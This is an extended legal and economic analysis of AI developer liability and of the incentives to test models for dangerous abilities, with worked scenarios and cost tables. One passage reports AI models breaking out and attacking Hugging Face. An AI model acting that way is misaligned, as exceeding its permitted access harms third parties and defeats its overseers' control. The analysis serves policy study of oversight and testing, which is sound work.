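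A 1995 Michigan law made drug makers immune from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and the drug and its label complied with that approval. A maker lost this immunity if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval, or had bribed an FDA official. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that, because of *Buckman*, patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split 4–4 in 2008, leaving the question open.

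Michigan's attorney general sued Merck to recover $20 million the state had spent on Vioxx, claiming Merck had misrepresented the drug's safety. A state appeals court dismissed the case in 2011 under the immunity because the FDA had approved the drug. Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024) reports testimony that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove in civil cases. Defenders of the immunity proposed replacing it with a presumption that approved drugs are safe, which patients could rebut. The legislature instead repealed the immunity, effective February 13, 2024. According to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and caps on some damages remain.

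Applied to AI, the Michigan exception would cover only deliberate misreporting that secured approval. A developer that filed an accurate 38% without mentioning the tuning method might have withheld information, but it would keep its immunity unless the patient proved that it did so on purpose and that the agency would otherwise have refused approval.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, so it doesn't apply to M, which was released in September 2025. Suppose instead that M came out on January 15, 2027, the attack happened that May, and the outside team published its 61% result in September.

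Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the patient could sue but the hospital could not. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The patient must normally prove that M was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

The central dispute would be whether M is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer would argue that M did what its user asked, and that a kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can stab with it. A recital extends a product's foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable", such as misuse by an inattentive machine operator, which is nothing like breaking into a hospital. The patient would reply that courts must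 consider how the maker presented the product, and that this developer had presented M as unable to do what it did. If the court finds M defective, the criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability.

The directive then makes the patient's case easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. The 61% result, together with hospital records linking the attack to M, would probably make the claim plausible. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. It presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, which could help a patient who cannot show that safeguards would have stopped the attack. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult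 and the defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Whether the presumption about safety requirements applies depends partly on when M became a systemic-risk model, which is disputed. If it became one at release, its developer failed to carry out the evaluations in Article 55 of the AI Act, and the patient could argue that the court must presume a defect. If the duties began only at designation, the developer had breached none of them by May. The Commission's guidelines support the later date but do not bind a national court. It is also unsettled whether Article 55 counts as a product safety requirement.

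### The defense that nobody could have known

A maker escapes liability under the directive if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the 1985 rules, the Court of Justice explained that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the maker knew or what its industry normally did. M's developer would fail this test because another developer had published the tuning method before M's release.

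If someone had invented the method only in March 2027, the outcome would depend on which date counts. The defense refers to the time of release "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. The developer would argue for the time of release. A recital supports the other reading, because it refers only to the period of control, and a company that can still supply software updates retains control. On that reading, the developer of a hosted M could not use the defense for an attack in May, two months after the method became public. It is less clear whether a developer still controls weights that people have downloaded, because the developer can publish a safer version but nobody has to install it.

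Member states can exclude the defense. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026, and may add new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will keep its general exclusion, Hungary limits the defense for medicines, and Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same facts. None of the exclusions that Reed Smith describes is specific to AI, though a state could propose one.

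The three kinds of error lead to different results under the American and European rules:

| Rule | Careless test | Sound miss | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is only evidence (most US states) | Liable if proper testing would have prevented the harm | Usually not liable | Liable, possibly with punitive damages |
| Federal approval blocks lawsuits (*Riegel*) | Protected unless it broke a federal requirement | Protected | No lawsuit for deceiving the agency; claims over broken federal requirements may survive |
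| Michigan's drug immunity, until 2024 | Protected | Protected | Unprotected if the deception was intentional and decisive |
| EU directive, if M is defective | Liable | Liable unless nobody could have discovered the defect | Liable |

Approval makes the biggest difference for careless developers, which are liable under the first rule and immune under the next two. Of the four rules, only the EU directive may require a developer to pay for a problem that sound testing missed, because the developer must prove that discovering it was impossible.

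### National laws in late 2026

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 others had drafts. Germany's parliament adopted its law in early October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. An Austrian patient therefore could not enforce the new rules directly against M's developer until Austria passes its own law, though Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

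Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree on harm from AI, in force since September 30, 2026, that lets courts order the disclosure of system logs and risk management files. If a party withholds them without justification, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the damage stems from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it. As under the American rule on compliance, complying with the Act does not by itself exclude liability, even with certification. The decree does not make developers liable without fault.

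Broader EU rules on fault are unlikely soon. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. When Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), and its final report is due late that year.

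### Test records at trial

In all these systems, the outcome could depend on the developer's own files, which the patient needs to show what the developer knew and the developer needs to show that it was careful. An example of the first use is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had sold the car without inexpensive fixes. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. It rejected Ford's argument that meeting federal safety standards should protect it from punitive damages.

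The entry on known gaps, in which a developer lists the elicitation methods it did not try, could likewise be evidence for either side. Suppose the testers wrote in M's file that they left out the published tuning method because it had raised an earlier model's score by only three points. That entry would prove that the developer knew of the method, but it would also give a reason for the omission that a jury might accept. If they had instead written "would probably take us over 50%, skip before launch", the entry could lead to punitive damages.

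Keeping no records could partly protect a developer in Europe. The directive's duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that never recorded its methods may have nothing to withhold and may avoid the presumption for refusing disclosure. But it would also have no records with which to rebut the other presumptions or prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Destroying records once a lawsuit is likely is much riskier, because American judges can tell jurors to assume that deliberately destroyed records were unfavorable.

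Good records can also prevent a lawsuit. At a hearing on the German bill, the law professor Gerhard Wagner argued that the prospect of disclosure in court would encourage companies to show their evidence early, which would deter hopeless claims, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). But a developer's files may also be used in lawsuits abroad. Lawyers increasingly use documents from American cases in foreign ones, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure.

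US and EU law differ on how courts treat work done after the attack. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the patient cannot prove negligence or a defect by pointing to safeguards that the developer added after the injury. Several appeals courts do not apply this rule to tests, so jurors could learn that the developer had retested M and got 61%. In the EU, courts assessing a defect must consider any recall or other safety intervention, including one by the company itself. A developer that blocks fine-tuning in October 2027 may therefore give the patient an argument that M was unsafe in May.

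### Warnings after release

Some American states require a company to warn people about dangers it discovers after a sale, even if the product was not defective when sold. Under section 10 of the Restatement, the question is whether a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn and can assume that they don't know about the risk;
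- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

These conditions fit a power tool better than they fit M. In the original example, the developer knows of the risk from May 1, 2026, when the outside team publishes its result. But the people in danger are all those whose computers an attacker might target, and the developer cannot identify them. It can identify its customers, but the attacker may be one of them. Notifying businesses that run M for others would be useful, because they can switch off fine-tuning. A reasonable developer that hosts M itself would switch off fine-tuning.

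German courts take a broader view of what a company must watch for. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a motorcyclist whose Honda was fitted with another company's fairing, which could make it unstable at high speed. The court held that a manufacturer must monitor and warn about dangers that arise when people combine its product with other companies' accessories. A tuning method that someone else publishes is similar to such an accessory, so M's developer might have to follow these publications and check how the methods affect M. The EU directive leaves fault-based national rules like this one in place, and they could apply to the version of M released in 2025.

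American courts rarely require a recall unless an authority has ordered one or the company has started one and handled it badly. The developer of an open-weight M would therefore not be liable merely because copies remain in circulation. But if a second criminal used the hosted M to attack another hospital in June 2026, and the developer had neither blocked fine-tuning nor checked the 61% result, even a sound original test would no longer protect it. The developer would have to explain what it did in the weeks after May 1.

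## Whether these rules lead developers to probe or to look away

M's developer cannot claim to be unaware of the 61% result after May 1, but before the release it could choose how much to find out. The rules on designation, fines, leniency, withdrawal and damages change the consequences of a high score for a developer, so they affect how hard it will look for one. Economists and lawyers have studied the same choice among makers of chemicals and consumer products since the 1980s.

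### Paying to learn about a risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the prospect of paying damages leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarize his argument in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. An uninsured party can learn the size of a risk before deciding how much care to take. Under strict liability, the party pays for all the harm it causes, so better information saves it as much as it saves society, and it will investigate as much as it should. Under a negligence rule, the result depends on whether negligence is judged only by how much care the party took or also by its decision to stay uninformed.

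In M's case, a weak test would be a good defense if a court asked only whether the developer's safeguards suited a model that scored 38%. If the court also asked whether a careful developer would have tried fine-tuning, as *Borel* suggests it should, the weak test would itself be the negligent act.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle object that most companies do have insurance, which can make ignorance attractive under either rule. Suppose M would cause €20 million in expected damages if it were above the threshold and none if it were below, and there is a one in five chance that it is above. An untested developer could insure itself for a fair premium of €4 million. After a test, the fair premium would be either nothing or €20 million. The average premium is still €4 million, but a cautious developer may prefer to pay that amount for certain. It would then decline even a free test, unless the result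 helped it prevent enough harm to make up for the risk of the higher premium.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model assumes that insurers charge fair prices and can see how much care each customer takes. In practice, insurers raise premiums after bad losses, which restores some of the incentive. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle also cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay out of their own pockets. It is unsettled whether AI developers will have similar cover, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Bajtelsmit and Thistle limit their argument to sanctions that insurance can cover, so it has little bearing on an order to withdraw M.

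### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A duty to publish test results can discourage companies from testing their products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that testing is free and concluded that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". If disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that every seller could have tested, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result. Any seller whose product is better than buyers assume then has a reason to publish, and in the end nearly everyone does. If the law forces sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers can infer that a silent seller never tested, so silence no longer looks suspicious and a seller can safely avoid testing.

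Thorough tests of AI models cost money, and buyers can rarely tell whether a company that reports no results has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a market with both features. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and the cost differs between firms. Buyers know the range of possible harm but not what a particular firm knows. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from firms that never tested.

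For example, suppose the possible harm is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and half of all firms have tested. If buyers expect harm of x from a silent firm, every tested firm with a result above x stays silent. Buyers' expectations are right on average when x is about 5.9, which is above the overall average of 5. About 41% of the tested firms then stay silent.

Polinsky and Shavell found that firms test more when they may stay silent about the results. A firm that tests can publish good news and suppress bad news, while a firm that doesn't test is suspected of hiding something. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers better information from each test but leads to fewer tests, so either rule can be better for society. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

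Their argument for allowing silence is weaker for M. The extra tests help because good results let buyers choose safe products with confidence. But the people most at risk from M are those whose computers a criminal attacks, and they never chose to buy it. They need the bad results, which a developer would suppress.

Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could control perfectly how much firms test, it should also make them publish the results. The AI Act tries to do something similar for systemic-risk models by requiring both evaluations and reports to the Commission. But a testing rule covers only what regulators thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers test with a flame for 30 minutes but not longer. A rule that required capability tests but did not mention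 fine-tuning would leave a similar gap.

### Makers who choose ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blames American liability law for part of the missing research on chemicals. Victims of a slow-acting chemical need scientific evidence that it causes their illness before they can sue. The manufacturer is best placed to produce that evidence, but a study that finds a danger will help the victims' lawyers, and even exemplary testing that finds none gives the manufacturer no reliable immunity. Wagner concludes that ignorance is the rational choice, because manufacturers risk enormous liability if they learn of a danger and almost none if they don't.

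She separates questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed six million rodents for up to two years. Ordinary animal tests are affordable, and she argues that manufacturers should be responsible for running them. M's 38% belongs with the questions nobody paid to answer, since the developer could have cheaply tried a published tuning method. An ability that only a method invented in 2028 could reveal would belong with the questions science cannot answer.

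Wagner's argument is strongest for diseases that appear decades after exposure. She accepts that it may not hold where harm is immediate, because the cause is easier to establish. A hospital notices at once that someone has shut down its computers, but it may never learn which model the attacker used. M's developer could find out from its logs if M is hosted, but not if M is open-weight.

Regulation can add to the problem. Wagner (2004) argues that laws reward ignorance when they don't require companies to study their own risks and then impose extra regulation on those that do. The EU's treatment of the original M fits this closely, because M's developer has no duty to run demanding tests and a high score could lead to a designation. Wagner also found that companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. M's developer could likewise attack the outside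 team's tuning data, although that objection might be correct.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposed that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which uses lawsuits to produce the missing research. Under such a remedy, a court could order M's developer to pay for independent tests of its other models.

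### A numerical model

These arguments support different conclusions, and their strength depends on the amounts of money involved. Suppose the developer has not yet released the larger M, the version trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the model is above the 50% line, the developer must add expensive safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is above the threshold | 0.2 |
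| c | Cost of a thorough test, which always detects the ability | €2 million |
| K | Cost of complying with the stricter duties | €50 million |
| F | Fine if outsiders expose a model the developer did not test | €60 million |
| q | Chance that outsiders find the ability | 0.4 or 0.8 |

The fine is the maximum the Commission could impose on a company with M's turnover. The other figures are invented, and the model assumes the developer cares only about its average cost.

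A developer that tests before release pays for the test and, one time in five, for compliance. Its expected cost is c + pK, or €12 million. A developer that does not test pays only if the model is above the threshold and outsiders find out, in which case it pays for both compliance and the fine. Its expected cost is pq(K + F), which is €8.8 million at q = 0.4 and €17.6 million at q = 0.8. The fine therefore deters a developer from skipping the test only if discovery is likely. More precisely, testing is cheaper when

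q > K/(K + F) + c/[p(K + F)],

which with these figures is 0.455 + 0.091, or about 0.55.

Most of the expected cost of testing comes from the duties that follow a high score, not from the price of the test. At q = 0.4, the developer would refuse even a free test, because complying with those duties would cost €10 million on average, compared with €8.8 million for not testing. To change the developer's mind at q = 0.4, the fine would have to exceed €100 million, which is 5% of its turnover and well above the AI Act's 3% ceiling.

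When q lies between 0.455, the first term of the formula, and the total of about 0.55, a developer would comply if it knew its model was above the threshold, but it would not test to find out. At q = 0.5, for example, complying costs €50 million and silence costs €55 million on average, while testing costs €12 million and not testing costs €11 million.

A developer also has less reason to test when it doubts that its model is above the threshold. If it puts the chance at 5%, testing pays only when q exceeds 0.82. Below about 3.3%, testing never pays, even if outsiders are certain to find the ability. A developer that has convinced itself its model is harmless will therefore ignore a fine of this size.

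Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes a similar weakness in lawsuits. Companies have less incentive to take care when they might not be sued or might be unable to pay. Regulation has a different weakness, because regulators know too little about the risk. He concludes that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation.

### Adding the rules one at a time

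The table shows the developer's expected cost under each rule, in millions of euros. Testing thoroughly before release costs €12 million under every rule, so a developer will choose any option that costs less.

| Developer's choice | q = 0.4 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test before release | 12 | 12 |
| No test, with no fine for the time before designation | 4 | 8 |
| No test, with the €60 million fine | 8.8 | 17.6 |
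| Retest after release, without leniency | 24 | 24 |
| Retest after release, with full leniency | 12 | 12 |
| Quick test that always misses, with a safe harbor for any documented test | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| No test, with the fine and a €100 million withdrawal loss for untested models | 16.8 | 33.6 |

The Commission's guidelines treat the original, smaller M as a case of late designation without a fine. Not testing then costs the developer at most €10 million, even if outsiders are certain to find the ability. A developer that considers only these costs would never test thoroughly. The guidelines protect developers from duties they could not have known about, but this protection also leaves them little financial reason to look for such abilities.

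A compliance window has a smaller effect, which depends on who gets it. Suppose complying in a hurry costs an extra €10 million. If developers exposed by outsiders get no window, not testing costs €9.6 million at q = 0.4 and €19.2 million at q = 0.8. A developer that tests before release can avoid the extra cost by postponing the launch. Giving everyone the same window removes this small advantage of testing.

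Leniency matters once the model is on sale. Without it, a developer that retests pays €2 million for the test and has a one in five chance of paying €110 million for compliance and the fine, for an expected cost of €24 million. Not retesting costs €22 million on average even if outsiders are certain to find the ability, so the developer would never retest. Full leniency lowers the expected cost of retesting to €12 million. The developer then retests if outsiders have an 80% chance of finding the ability (q = 0.8), since not retesting costs an average of €17.6 million, but not if the chance is 40% (q = 0.4), since not retesting costs €8.8 million. Leniency therefore leads to retesting only when outside testing is likely enough to find the ability.

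Full leniency also makes testing after release no more expensive than testing before, so a developer could launch first and check later. The Commission could prevent this by keeping a quarter of the fine, or €15 million. Retesting would then cost €15 million, which is more than testing before launch but less than staying ignorant at q = 0.8. Late testing is also less useful. Bajtelsmit and Thistle stress that information about a risk is useful only if it arrives before a decision it could change. After a late retest, the developer of a hosted M can still switch off fine-tuning, but a developer that has published the weights has already made its most important decision.

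The safe harbor for any documented test does the most damage. For €0.2 million, the developer can buy a test that always misses the ability, and it then owes only the cost of compliance if outsiders find it. This is the cheapest choice at both values of q, and it gives the developer records that look like evidence of care. A foreseeability condition like SB 1047's would help if courts applied it reliably. At q = 0.8, the thorough test becomes cheaper once the developer expects to lose its protection in more than about 40% of the cases that come to light.

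A safe harbor that protects careless developers removes most of the fine's effect, but one for careful developers gives up little in fines because they rarely need it. Suppose the thorough test misses the ability one time in 10. At q = 0.8, a developer that tested thoroughly would then expect to pay €12.8 million without a safe harbor and €11.8 million with one.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that sellers who design their own tests are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certificates. "Below the threshold" is such a certificate, because it does not show whether the model scored 10% or 49%, or how hard anyone tried to raise the score. The paper also finds that a planner could give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass. For AI, this supports requiring minimum test methods for the safe harbor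 instead of rewarding every test.

The threat of withdrawal is the only rule in the table that makes testing worthwhile at q = 0.4, because the developer stands to lose far more than the fine. The threat must apply only to models that the developer did not test thoroughly, since a loss that also fell on tested models would not reward testing. Not testing becomes cheaper again if the developer thinks the Commission would order a withdrawal in fewer than 40% of the cases it discovers. The Commission can also do no more than fine a provider that refuses to withdraw a model, so a developer could refuse and limit its loss to another €60 million. Not testing would then cost €13.6 million at q = 0.4, barely more than the thorough test.

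### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the developer's costs, so it cannot show how much testing would be best for society. Suppose nobody else would find the ability, and compliance would prevent all the harm. The thorough test is then worth its price to society only if an unprotected AI model above the threshold would cause more than €60 million in harm on average. A single attack on a hospital might cause less harm than that, while an attack on a power grid could cause far more.

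Lawsuits would make the developer bear some of this harm. At q = 0.4, the thorough test becomes cheaper once the developer expects to pay more than €16 million in damages for a model above the threshold. If the harm were €100 million, victims would have to win full compensation in about one case in six to reach that amount. They may win less often, because it is hard to trace an attack to a particular model.

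Concern for reputation could push developers toward testing or away from it. A developer caught without a proper test may lose customers, which is a further reason to test. But a developer that announces that its own model is dangerous may also lose customers, especially to rivals that have not tested theirs. Some developers might instead gain customers from such an announcement, because a business that wants to find flaws in its own software may prefer a model that is good at hacking.

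Compliance may also cost far more than €50 million if a competitor launches while safeguards delay M by three months. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee, asked whether OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training had changed their mind about government intervention, said no, because only the leading companies are able to slow down. But rivals also publish elicitation methods, and each new method makes it easier for outsiders to expose a weak test.

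In the model, every untested developer also pays the same fine. In reality, a developer that skipped a test it had promised may pay more than one that ran an ordinary test and missed the ability. Partial effort is therefore more attractive than in the model, because a developer can reduce its fine by testing only to its industry's average standard. Developers also have reasons to test besides the law. They need to know what their AI models can do in order to sell them, and many employees want to know whether the models are safe.

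### Evidence from chemicals and drugs

Chemicals provide the clearest evidence that companies leave risks unstudied. Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997), based on a random sample, the most basic safety information was unavailable for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States. The fund is an advocacy group, but an EPA study a year later found a full set of basic tests for only 7% of the chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities.

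These figures show that the tests were missing, but not why. Manufacturers may have feared what they would find, or they may have wanted to save money. Wagner blames liability law only in part, along with market and regulatory failures.

A rule in the original Toxic Substances Control Act comes closer to a test of the theory. A company that wanted to sell a new chemical had to send the EPA any safety data it already had, but it did not have to produce any. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices companies submitted contained health or safety test data. This is what Matthews and Postlewaite's argument would predict, although the cost of the tests could also explain much of it. A duty to report can also fail when a company does have the evidence, as it did when DuPont stayed silent about PFOA for two decades.

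After *Toxic Ignorance*, the EPA, the chemical industry and the Environmental Defense Fund set up a voluntary program, and from 1998 companies promised basic safety data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals. The companies faced both public embarrassment and the threat of compulsory tests, so the program does not show that embarrassment alone would have been enough. Much of the promised information already existed in company files, but the companies had held it back for years and produced it once outsiders had shown exactly what was missing.

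Medicine works differently because a company cannot sell a drug without testing it. The incentive to test weakens after approval, when further trials can only put the company's market at risk. Makena's confirmatory trial, for example, took nearly a decade. However, since 1997 US law has offered companies six more months without generic competition if they complete studies in children that the FDA has requested. They get the extra months whether or not the drug works in children. Companies accepted most of the FDA's requests in the program's early years.

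An equivalent reward for AI would be cheap in the numerical model. At q = 0.4, the developer saves €3.2 million by not testing, so a slightly larger payment for completing a thorough test would change its choice. The results would have to go directly to the authority, because a developer that learned privately that its model was above the threshold would still stay silent, at an average cost of €44 million, rather than comply at a cost of €50 million.

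### Evidence from AI so far

These rules are new, and no study has yet compared how thoroughly AI developers test with and without them. The best available evidence concerns what developers disclose, not how thoroughly they test.

Developers sometimes publish bad news without a legal duty. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. But a break-in has a victim who can go public, so the chance of discovery was already high. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. If M's developer had left fine-tuning out of a test, nobody outside the company would have noticed, so voluntary disclosure is much less likely there.

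### Access for outside evaluators

The model's result depends almost entirely on q, which the law can raise without raising fines, for example by letting more people test. Suppose each outside team independently has a 20% chance of finding M's ability. One team gives q = 0.2, three give 0.49 and four give 0.59, which is enough to make the thorough test cheaper. Real teams are less independent, because they read the same papers and may all overlook the same method. Four teams with different approaches would therefore raise q more than 10 that copy each other.

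Outside teams need the developer's permission to fine-tune a hosted model, but not an open-weight one. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

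This creates a conflict of interest. Every 10-point rise in q adds €2.2 million to the expected cost of a developer that has not tested, which gives it a reason to refuse outsiders access or limit them to ordinary use. A developer that has tested thoroughly pays €12 million whatever q is, and can open its model at little risk. Willingness to let outsiders fine-tune a model is some evidence that the developer has done so itself. Refusal is weaker evidence that it has not, because a developer may also want to protect trade secrets or prevent misuse.

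Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. They recommend the next level, which relies less on a company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. But an auditor could have found M's ability without the highest level, though it would have needed permission to fine-tune M, the published method and a contract that did not let the developer suppress the result.

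### Whistleblowers and government testing

Protecting employees who report wrongdoing makes the authorities more likely to learn what a company knows. Suppose it raises the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.6 for a developer whose tests have found the ability. Staying silent would then cost the developer €66 million on average, so it would comply. But employees cannot report a result that nobody has obtained. If the chance of discovery for untested models stays at 0.4, not testing still costs only €8.8 million on average, so the protection gives the developer one more reason not to test.

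Lawmakers can avoid this by making the missing test itself a violation that employees can report. SB 53 does so only for steps that a large developer has promised in its framework, so employees cannot report a missing test as a violation if the developer never promised to run it.

Government testing works even when developers choose not to find out what their models can do, because it does not depend on what they know. Suppose an authority picked one in three models at random and tested each as thoroughly as a good developer would. If outsiders already had a 40% chance of finding the ability, the combined chance would be 60%, and not testing would cost €13.2 million. With 30 models a year, the authority would need 10 tests at €2 million each, or €20 million a year. It would also find some dangerous abilities directly, whereas a fine works only by changing what developers do.

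Random selection matters because, if the authority tested only models that had already raised concern, developers could avoid its tests by not producing worrying results. The AI Office's power to check compliance does not depend on a previous bad result, so it could pick the larger M at random. It could not easily do so with the original M before designation, even though that model's developer has the weakest financial reason to probe it.
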